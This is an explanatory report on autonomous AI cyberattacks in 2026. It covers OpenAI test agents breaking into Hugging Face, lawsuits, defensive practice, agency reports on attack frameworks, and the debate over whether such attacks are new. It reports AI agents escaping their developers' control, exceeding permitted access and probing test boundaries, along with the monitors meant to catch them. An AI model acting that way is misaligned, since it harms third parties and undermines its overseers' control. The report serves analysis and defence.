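OpenAI paused an important stage of training for the models it planned to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold as of late August. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its strongest models' written reasoning during tests that involve tools. Anthropic introduced monitors that can stop a test when a model probes its boundaries, and it set stricter rules for outside partners.

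Within days, on July 23, two members of the US Congress, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cites the breach as an example. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. In August, 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama, one of those states, also issued a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

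California went further and sued OpenAI on November 16. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the public. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, making the attack "entirely foreseeable", and that it misled the public about its safety measures. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

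Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened.

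OpenAI's account supports part of California's case. The company admits it should have acted sooner on some of the early signs. It had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

The incidents at other developers support OpenAI's claim that the problem is widespread, but most became public only after the Hugging Face breach, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI should have foreseen. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. That number is hard to judge without knowing what OpenAI counted as a loss of control or how often it happened at other developers.

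## Do these attacks call for different defences?

The imaginary company from the earlier examples lost money in one attack because an accounts clerk believed an email. It lost its customer database in the other because of a forgotten test server and a password in a file. Neither better training for the clerk nor an update to the server would have stopped both attacks. The defences differ most at the point of entry. They overlap much more once an intruder is inside, because a limit on what an account can reach applies however the intruder got the account.

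| Measure | Effect on AI-written phishing | Effect on an agent breaking in |
|---|---|---|
| Staff training | Fewer people respond, and more report the message | None, unless the agent also writes to people |
| Mail filtering | Fewer messages arrive | None, with the same exception |
| Sign-in that cannot be phished | Fake login pages stop working | Stolen passwords stop working, but software flaws and programs' keys still do |
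| Fast patching | Little | Closes known flaws |
| Removing exposed keys and default passwords | Little | Removes some of the easiest ways in |
| Requiring a login on every interface | Little | Keeps the agent away from data that anyone could request |
| Limiting what one account can reach | Less damage after someone is fooled | The agent cannot spread as far |
| Watching for unusual activity | Can reveal a login from an odd place | Can reveal bursts of requests and rapid retries |

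### People, passwords and programs

Mail filters and training reduce the number of people who fall for phishing, but a large organization can rarely get that number to zero. Suppose training brings the click rate down to 1%. If 300 employees get a message and each decides independently, three will click on average, and the chance that nobody clicks is about 5%.

Phishing-resistant sign-in depends less on people's judgement. The best-known kind is the passkey, a cryptographic key on the user's phone or computer that works only with the website it was created for. A clerk with a passkey has no password to type into a fake page. But passkeys might not have stopped EvilTokens, because its victims approved the attacker's login on a real Microsoft page. A company can turn off that sign-in process for staff who don't need it.

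The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends phishing-resistant sign-in against agents as well in its December 1 alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). The alert also urges organizations to remove older sign-in methods. A passkey adds little protection if the account still accepts a stolen password. But many of the credentials that agents find belong to programs, such as the key a website uses to connect to its database. No person signs in with such a key, so a passkey can't replace it. The company has to keep the key out of anywhere outsiders can read it, and change it if it leaks.

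CISA also recommends connecting fewer systems to the internet, giving each account only the permissions it needs, and dividing networks into separate parts. Otto (2026) reports in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* that Italy's cyber agency observed attacks in which agents used one compromised machine to reach others with no direct internet connection. At the imaginary company, blocking connections from test servers to the rest of the network would have closed the agent's route to the database, even after it had found the administrator's password.

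### The NCSC's account of the autumn attacks

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post of November 24, describes a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organizations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks, most prominently ARTEX. The attackers' software looked for weaknesses across all of an organization's internet-facing systems in quick succession and tried to exploit them. According to the agency, as quoted in Whitehouse's *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026), some services went down, and in other cases the attackers gained a foothold from which agents or sometimes people continued the attack.

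The weaknesses were all familiar. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) lists credentials left in code repositories, mistakes in the files that set up cloud systems, default passwords, missing login requirements, and flaws in APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The agents' tools were also common, and a typical attacker could have used them without AI.

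The UK's NCSC thinks agents have made attackers faster and more persistent (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An agent tries everything it finds, learns immediately from its failures and costs little to run on many targets. It may need only minutes to find a key that has been forgotten for years. Attackers keep costs down by using open models or buying access from illegal resellers. *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (YAC News, 2026) reports that, in a laboratory test by the Dutch cyber agency, ARTEX took over an outdated server running GitLab, a program for managing software code, in 35 minutes and for €2.

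Trying everything also makes agents noisy, so the NCSC considers them easy to detect for now. It advises organizations to limit how many requests an account can make and to watch for rapid retries. But an attacker can evade per-account limits by using dozens of accounts, as in the failed attack on Perplexity. The NCSC also warns that future frameworks may prioritize stealth.

The NCSC concluded that best practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. That is plausible for the weaknesses it described. For example, an agent can't find a key in public code if nobody put one there. However, the conclusion is based only on attacks that someone noticed.

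The conclusion also depends on which models attackers had in the autumn. AISI's Zero Energy network followed many recommended practices, according to KBY Technologies, yet GPT-6.2 Astra took it over every time. This result doesn't refute the NCSC, because best practice includes having people respond to alerts, and Zero Energy had nobody doing so.

### Patching in hours

Many organizations find prompt patching the hardest part of best practice. The credit rating company Moody's found that organizations took a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days to fix others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The data are from February 2026, so organizations may have sped up since.

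The August campaign against PaperCut shows how little time defenders may have. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that one operator used a few hundred agents, which went from an empty workspace to their first real break-in in under four hours. The next morning, the agents compromised 11 organizations in 26 seconds, a figure that also appears in GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild*. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reports that they broke into 440 servers in all, at 395 organizations in 48 countries.

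If organizations patched at a steady rate, with a median patching time of 87 days, about 3% would have fixed the PaperCut flaws in the four days between disclosure and the attacks. Many react faster to an urgent warning, so the true share was probably higher. But a company that installs updates once a month would usually have been too late. On December 1, the NCSC asked organizations to patch internet-facing systems within hours rather than days.

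Even patching within hours is sometimes too slow. Ezra and Zhang report that in October, attempts to exploit two PHP flaws that had leaked reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix came out. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a software developer whose agents found an unpatched flaw from only a rough idea of what it was. Open-source projects often keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix, but this protects users less if a rumour is enough for an attacker to find it. Until there is a fix, organizations have to rely on other measures, such as taking the system off the internet, restricting who can reach it or watching it closely.

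The number of fixes is growing too. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports the NCSC's warning that AI would uncover many old flaws in quick succession and force organizations to install a rush of updates. By autumn the wave seemed to have started. Microsoft had set three monthly records in a row for the number of security updates, and the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October. Disclosures more than doubled between January and August, so a security team that could only just keep up in January would have fallen behind by August, even working at the same pace.

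Organizations can start with the most dangerous flaws, as CISA advises. Attackers exploit only a small fraction of the flaws that become public, but a company often doesn't know which ones it can ignore until attacks begin, and in the PaperCut campaign some victims then had only seconds to respond. Exposure is a better guide, so a serious flaw in a public web server should be fixed before the same flaw on a machine that outsiders can't reach.

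Fast patching has its own risks, because an update can break the system it is meant to protect. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that American policymakers were already looking into outages that widespread patching seemed to have helped cause. After discovering agent activity, the Canadian government warned on November 30 that it might take some public web pages and services offline while it installed patches.

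Some organizations cannot patch quickly. A hospital may have to wait for a manufacturer to approve an update to a scanner, and a factory may be able to stop its machines only a few times a year. Some systems are so old that nobody makes updates for them. The NCSC advises owners to replace or disconnect any internet-facing system that they can't scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that it may already be compromised. It also suggests moving many systems behind a company VPN. The VPN needs especially careful maintenance, since the 2025 extortionist got into victims' networks through compromised VPNs.

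The claim that best practice prevents nearly everything is true for these organizations mainly in the sense that they could have spent the money earlier. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made much the same point in a speech when he blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap", including delayed upgrades and systems kept running after their makers stopped supporting them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). That explains why the weaknesses exist, but a hospital can't replace all its equipment before the next attack.

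### Using the same models for defence

Defenders can use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a separate copy of the institute's own research platform, which held no real data. The attacker's role began with an ordinary researcher's access, and the goal was to obtain credentials or data that the researcher should not be able to reach. AISI used several leading models in three ways:

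- a coding agent reviewed the platform's source code
- an autonomous agent probed the running system
- a security researcher directed a model and approved each of its actions

Both the autonomous agent and the directed model found a setup mistake that let an ordinary user access other people's work and data without any action by the victims. Exploiting it took five steps. AISI's engineers could follow the route but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for under £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens.

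Those costs leave out staff time. The source code review was the easiest to start and produced the most warnings marked "high" or "critical", but it took the most human work. Many of the flaws were less serious than the model's warnings indicated or impossible to exploit in practice. Some reflected deliberate choices, and AISI had already dealt with others elsewhere in the code. Only experienced engineers who knew the platform could sort them reliably. A small company may be able to afford the £150 but have nobody who can sort the warnings.

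An agent's noisy activity helps only defenders whose monitoring is good enough to detect it. In the exercise, a basic commercial alert system did not flag any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system noticed some of it, including repeated attempts to use other credentials and unexpected traffic.

The British government has used AI in the same way on a larger scale. Its Project DROMOS began as a four-week pilot and expanded to live government systems, where it found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. The NCSC also plans a £70 million centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

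### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

In the NCSC post *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), published in September, senior NCSC technologist Dave Chismon argued that, for now, attackers gain more from AI than defenders do. Martin (2026) summarizes his two main reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. The first is that attackers get clearer feedback. An attacking agent can tell whether an exploit worked and whether to try again, while a defending agent may have no clear sign that its action made the organization safer.

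Chismon's other reason is that mistakes do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed exploit usually does an attacker little harm, but defenders work on systems that people are using, and a bad firewall rule can stop a business as effectively as an attack. Someone therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which slows the response.

The argument about feedback is strongest for the initial break-in. Later in an attack, an agent can also misread its results, as Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign. The argument about mistakes applies at every stage, and better models would weaken it only if defenders trusted those models with live systems.

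The NCSC was more hopeful in its annual review in November. It expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, who own their systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. An attacker has to discover how a network works, while its owner can give a model the source code and a list of every machine. AISI used this advantage in its exercise and fixed the flaw before any known attacker had found it.

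The two views are compatible, because the review also warns that defenders will gain this advantage only with clear direction and investment. Attackers can use new models as soon as they get them, while defenders have to change how they work. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but also clears the undergrowth. Once AI finds a flaw and a company fixes it, attackers can no longer use it. Joyce's comparison will hold only if developers remove flaws faster than they add new ones.

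In the meantime, Chismon suggests starting with uses of AI where a mistake does little harm, such as summarizing threat reports for human analysts. Hugging Face's use of a language model to sort security alerts is another example. For riskier uses, the NCSC recommends judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Locking the accounts clerk out of her account for ten minutes is less risky than disconnecting the whole company from the internet, because it affects only one person and is easier to undo.

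CISA advises organizations to decide before an attack who may carry out containment measures, and to approve and test those measures in advance. An employee on night duty can then cut off a compromised server without first asking the board. This could matter a great deal against an agent that needs only minutes to move from one machine to the next. Britain is also trying to automate more of the response through Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive agents. Its first phase will focus on detecting and blocking attacks. Chismon acknowledges that the problem of making autonomous defence safe enough is still unsolved.

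### What AI developers can stop

Developers of closed models have a defence that victims lack. Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can look for signs of an attack across many requests, even if each one looks harmless by itself.

In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic could connect the requests to one group and cut off its access. Resold access makes that harder, because requests from many of the reseller's customers arrive mixed together under the name of the account's real owner. Closing a stolen account stops an attacker only until the reseller supplies another. Developers may therefore have to treat the theft and resale of access as a separate security problem, and watch vetted customers' accounts for signs that somebody else is using them.

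Attackers who run open-weight models themselves escape this monitoring because their requests never reach the developer. The PaperCut campaign used a cheap open-weight model. According to Johnson, Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that the safeguards on older open models are easy to overcome. Loui also described an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked the agent for a way in, without explaining how to look for one. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

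Monitoring closed models can therefore delay attackers' use of the newest abilities, but only briefly, because open-weight models are just four to seven months behind. The delay is still useful if organizations use it to fix their systems. An NCSC forecast warned that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes.

Withdrawing attack software, like withdrawing an open-weight model, does not remove existing copies. The security company ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI after attackers abused it, but independent copies remain available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

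Many criminals still struggle to run such software. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that people on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn. He is watching for paid services that would run the frameworks for their customers. Such services would let less skilled criminals use agents, but unlike a free download, they would have operators, servers and payment records that police could target.

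## Is this a separate kind of threat or ordinary hacking done faster?

Most defences that work against AI agents, such as patching software quickly and limiting what each account can reach, also work against human hackers. This is a reason to doubt that autonomous attacks are a new kind of threat. If agents also exploit the same flaws as people, perhaps only the speed and price of hacking have changed. The opposing view is that hacking has always depended on a small number of skilled people, so an attack that doesn't need them is a different problem even when every step is familiar.

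Governments will spend money on replacing old servers and installing missing updates whether they see autonomous attacks as faster hacking or as a new threat, but those that see a new threat will also want rules for the models and the companies that run them.

### The case for "nothing new"

CSIS made the fullest case that AI-driven attacks are ordinary hacking done faster, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It considers fears about these attacks "understandable, but misplaced", because the urgent problem is that AI makes existing methods faster, cheaper and more accessible. The security company CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by adversaries using AI in 2025 than in 2024. CSIS sees "a change in timelines, not in type" because most of those attacks relied on known methods.

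Several attackers who used AI gained little that was new. According to CrowdStrike, LameHug, malware that had a model write its commands, showed no meaningful gain in effectiveness. Two ransomware families had the same encryption flaws because both used templates from one criminal chatbot. In the breach of nine Mexican government agencies, one capable person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to examine hundreds of servers and refine exploits quickly, but still directed every stage. CSIS called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" and treated the 2025 espionage campaign as an exception.

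The argument is about priorities as well as facts, because security teams have limited time. CSIS fears that teams preparing for AI-discovered zero-days will neglect stolen passwords and slow patching. It wants policymakers to fund fixes for these basic weaknesses instead of planning around speculative worst cases.

The UK's NCSC took a similar view in its 2026 annual review. Martin reports that Horne, its chief executive, said the risk was rising "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, adds that 88% of incidents at large organizations began through a public-facing application, phishing, a valid account or a remote service. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking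 countries, expects AI to intensify existing activity more than to replace it with new methods, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The review's figures cover the year to August 31, 2026, so they exclude the autumn attacks. But the NCSC found familiar weaknesses in those attacks too, which supports the claim about methods. CSIS's description of autonomous attacks as aspirational was outdated within months, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Google found exploit_agent. These cases don't undermine the rest of the CSIS argument, because an attack can be fully autonomous and still use old methods.

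Another argument on this side was that the predicted wave of attacks had not arrived. Martin noted in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks, and officials still saw no matching rise in exploitation when the review came out on November 3. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported its "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. The lack of a wave was evidence about 2026 up to that point, but a weak basis for predicting later months.

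### The case for a new threat

Google said in November, "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived." Matthews quotes this along with a warning that the technology could let criminals with limited technical expertise carry out cyberattacks. The title of Google's report claims that threats from AI agents have crossed an important threshold, according to Le Fil IA's *Une IA capable de mener seule des cyberattaques frappe des sites français* (2026), an AI-written summary. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* reports that Google also called attackers' adoption of agentic frameworks a "paradigm shift towards intrusions occurring at machine speed".

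According to SecurityBrief Asia, Google's research two months earlier had described an incremental shift rather than a sudden jump to full autonomy. The main new evidence since then was one exposed server. It shows that an unattended attack had probably happened, but not that such attacks had become common, which the word "era" suggests.

One argument for treating autonomous attacks as a new threat is that lowering a cost can create a problem the cost had prevented. Swindlers sent the same kinds of fraudulent messages by letter long before email, but every letter needed a stamp. When sending a message became almost free, a swindler could profit even if one person in a hundred thousand replied. The result was spam, which needed its own filters and laws. Hacking has cost much more than postage because each serious intrusion took hours of a skilled person's time. If agents remove most of that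 cost, attacks that were never worth the trouble become worthwhile.

Horne also made this argument in his sentence about the annual review, where he said that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws "at a scale that was once unimaginable". A month later, his agency, the NCSC, called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies. The NCSC thinks attackers are using old methods at a new scale, and the two sides disagree mainly about which of these matters more.

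Swiss figures show why the first side has not yet conceded. Switzerland's cyber agency, the NCSC, confirmed five attacks by AI agents in November. Its *Semi-Annual Report 2026/1* (2026) counts 27,128 voluntary reports of cyber incidents in the first half of the year. Fraud dominated these reports, and telephone scams were particularly well established. Although the counts cover different periods, and a break-in at an electricity supplier can matter more than thousands of scam calls, people in Switzerland were far more likely to encounter fraud than an attack by an autonomous agent.

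### Four tests

Whether autonomous attacks are a separate kind of threat depends on what they are compared with. The table compares them with AI-written phishing and with hacking by people, using four criteria that both sides of the debate could accept.

| Criterion | Compared with AI-written phishing | Compared with conventional hacking |
|---|---|---|
| A different mechanism | Met: the agent acts on machines, not on people's judgement | Not met: the techniques are the same |
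| Different attackers or victims | Partly met: unskilled criminals could already phish, but agents also threaten organizations whose staff are hard to fool | Partly met: less skilled people can attack, and small targets become worthwhile |
| A different limit on scale | Met: weak systems and computing costs, instead of people's replies | Met: computing costs, instead of skilled labour |
| Different accountability | Met only if nobody intended the attack | Met only if nobody intended the attack |

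A skilled human could have done everything that agents did in the published cases. People studied vendors' fixes to work out the original flaw long before exploit_agent did. On Zero Energy, the models worked much as human experts do in an unfamiliar network. AI has made some new kinds of attack possible, such as hiding instructions in a document so that a company's AI assistant follows them. But in those attacks AI is the target, and the attacker can be an ordinary person.

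CSIS reports that CrowdStrike expected mid-tier groups to gain the most from AI, such as the ransomware gang Akira, which has hit more than 250 organizations. These groups know enough to check a model's output but had lacked the staff to work quickly, while beginners often couldn't recognize the model's mistakes. This reasoning is weaker for an agent that runs its own exploit and sees whether it worked than for a tool that hands its output to a person. RAND's April 2026 study found that such agents helped people without special expertise.

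Real attacks provide little evidence either way. Nobody has publicly identified the people behind the best-known attacks of the autumn, so they could be newcomers or experienced hackers who have changed tools.

By this criterion, agents make hacking more like phishing. A criminal can already subscribe to a phishing kit and target thousands of victims without understanding how the kit works. Before agents, it was harder to buy hacking tools that could be used on that scale with so little expertise.

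Autonomous attacks are easier to scale up than attacks by human experts. Suppose ten experts attack networks like The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, each spending 20 hours per network. In a 40-hour week, the team can work through 20 networks. An attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 60 runs at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on Zero Energy, a harder network. To double its output, the team would need ten more experts, while the other attacker would need another $10,000 or somebody else's account. The comparison favors the agent because nobody was defending Zero Energy, but money is still easier to find than ten expert criminals.

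Older automation could reach more machines than any known AI campaign. WannaCry infected far more computers than the 440 servers in the PaperCut attacks, without skilled labour for each victim. But it attacked every victim the same way, while an AI agent can try a different way into each company and look for whatever is valuable there. Attackers previously had to choose between reaching many victims and tailoring the attack to each one.

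As attacks require less human labour, other factors will limit them. Agents can break in only where they find a weakness, and a company that repairs its systems after an attack is no longer an easy target. Criminals also have to turn access into money, and a gang that breaks into 400 companies in a night may have to conduct 400 ransom negotiations unless agents take over that work too.

Someone who tells an agent to attack a company can hardly use the agent's independence as an excuse. The Morris worm ran without its creator's involvement and spread further than he intended, but a US jury still convicted him in 1990. An appeals court later ruled that prosecutors had to prove he meant to gain unauthorized access, but not that he meant to cause damage.

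That rule is harder to apply to the break-ins during AI tests, because the developers did not intend their agents to access the victims' systems. California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes civil claims, not criminal charges. A court can therefore assign responsibility for an accidental attack, but it has to look at how the company supervised its agent, because nobody planned a crime.

CSIS thinks AI makes it harder to find the person responsible for an attack, because it disguises the habits of coders as well as writers. It thinks this weakens the indictments and sanctions that depend on attribution. This is a significant exception, since CSIS otherwise finds only a change in speed. However, when an attacker uses a commercial model, the developer has records that would not exist if a person had done the work by hand.

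Accidents could also provide cover for deliberate attacks. A government that used an agent to attack a foreign hospital could claim that the agent had escaped from an experiment. The hospital, like Hugging Face, might be unable to tell from its own records whether the attack was deliberate. Nobody is known to have done this, but hardly anyone would have believed the excuse before 2026.

### Where institutions draw the line

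MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* classifies the 2025 espionage campaign under techniques, most of which apply equally to human intruders, such as using valid accounts, scanning for flaws and collecting data from databases. Only one of the 26 techniques and sub-techniques listed has AI in its name, and it covers how the group obtained Claude rather than what Claude then did.

This supports the view that the mechanism is old, but it cannot settle whether autonomous attacks are a separate kind of threat, because ATT&CK catalogues methods and doesn't show whether a person or an AI chose them. Besides the chaining of stages, Sophos cites two behaviours of the most capable attackers that Anthropic found missing from the catalogue in June: changing direction in real time and letting AI direct the execution. All three behaviours concern who makes the decisions during an attack.

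Sophos classifies attacks by whether a person or an AI agent carries them out. A phishing email that a model drafts and a person sends is "AI-generated", and so is an exploit that a model writes and a person launches. These attacks work differently, but a person carries out both. An intrusion in which the agent performs the steps is "AI-orchestrated", even if a person gained the initial access. Some attacks fit more than one category. Sophos puts parts of the Mexican breach in each of these two, whereas CSIS emphasizes that a person directed all of it.

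The categories help when reading statistics. Sophos warns that a claim like "AI-related incidents are up 300%" is meaningless if it combines AI-written phishing with quite different incidents. CrowdStrike's 89% figure is similarly weak as a measure of autonomous attacks, because an adversary can count as "AI-enabled" without letting an agent run anything. But Sophos also describes malicious use of AI in general as a problem of productivity and volume, so it is possible to classify these attacks separately and still hold the CSIS view.

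California's frontier AI law, SB 53, makes autonomy a legal criterion for cyberattacks. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that materially contributes, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. Expert-level assistance from the model is enough for biological and other weapons of mass destruction, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

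The 2025 espionage campaign would probably have fallen outside this part of California's definition however much damage it did, because people approved the important steps. A lawyer could argue about whether two to ten minutes of review is "meaningful". The same clause also covers extortion and theft by false pretences, so a model that ran an enormous scam without supervision would qualify even if it hacked nothing. The definition's main distinction is between supervised and unsupervised AI, and phishing can involve either.

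The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists "cyber offence" among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, focusing on large-scale, sophisticated attacks. A model can add to this risk by lowering the barriers for attackers or by increasing the damage they can do, and automation can do either. The code treats the loss of human control over a model as a separate risk, so the Hugging Face breach would raise questions under both headings.

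AI companies set their own thresholds, at which they promise stronger safeguards. They often revise the documents that define these thresholds. The table gives the wording of specific 2025 versions alongside the two public rules.

| Document | What it measures | Role of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Deaths, injuries or property damage from one incident | Required for cyberattacks |
| EU code of practice | Lower barriers to large, sophisticated attacks, or greater impact | One possible cause |
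| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Whether a model can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Central |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Whether the model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | Not required |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | No fixed cyber threshold; the company was to watch for models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | One of two routes |

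OpenAI measured what a model can do by itself, which a test like Zero Energy can show fairly directly. OpenAI's next level up, "critical", included models that can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. The company's description of Astra in September 2026 comes close to that. Google measured how much harm a model adds, which also depends on who uses it and what they could have done without it. A model could pass only OpenAI's threshold if capable attackers already had something as good, or only Google's if it never completed an attack alone but made thousands of mediocre hackers much better.

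### A forecast from 2025

In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely up to 2027 and that skilled people would need to remain involved. Google's November 2026 report makes that forecast look clearly wrong.

The forecast, however, included the word "advanced". The assessment's glossary doesn't define the term, but elsewhere the assessment associates advanced operations with highly capable states, which suggests something beyond ordinary crime. Exploit_agent falls short of that because it relies on recently patched flaws and leaves conspicuous traces, and it may not be "end-to-end" either. On a fair reading, Google's report doesn't contradict the forecast, because the forecast specified "advanced".

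The NCSC forecast that advanced cyberattacks would need skilled people to stay involved. OpenAI's accident contradicts this, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face used several zero-days with no person directing them. That seems to meet any requirement for an "advanced" attack, except perhaps secrecy. The NCSC could reply that it was forecasting what hostile actors would do, and OpenAI was not attacking anyone. That is a reasonable defence of its prediction about attackers, but not of its claim that an advanced intrusion would need skilled people.

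"Unlikely" also has a numerical meaning in British intelligence assessments, about 25% to 35%. About three in ten events given a 30% chance should happen, so one of them happening doesn't prove the forecaster's judgement was bad. The assessment also warned that technical surprise was likely. Some of its other judgements have held up, including that AI would almost certainly shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation, which was already down to days.

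The NCSC's newer assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, looks ahead to 2028. The agency's recent public forecasts are mostly about scale and routine use. It expects attackers to use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. It also considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will play a part in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by then. The ransomware forecast will be easier to check than the 2025 forecast, but also easier to fulfil. Malware that gets a few commands from a model, as LameHug did in 2025, could count as AI-powered even if people ran the rest of the attack.
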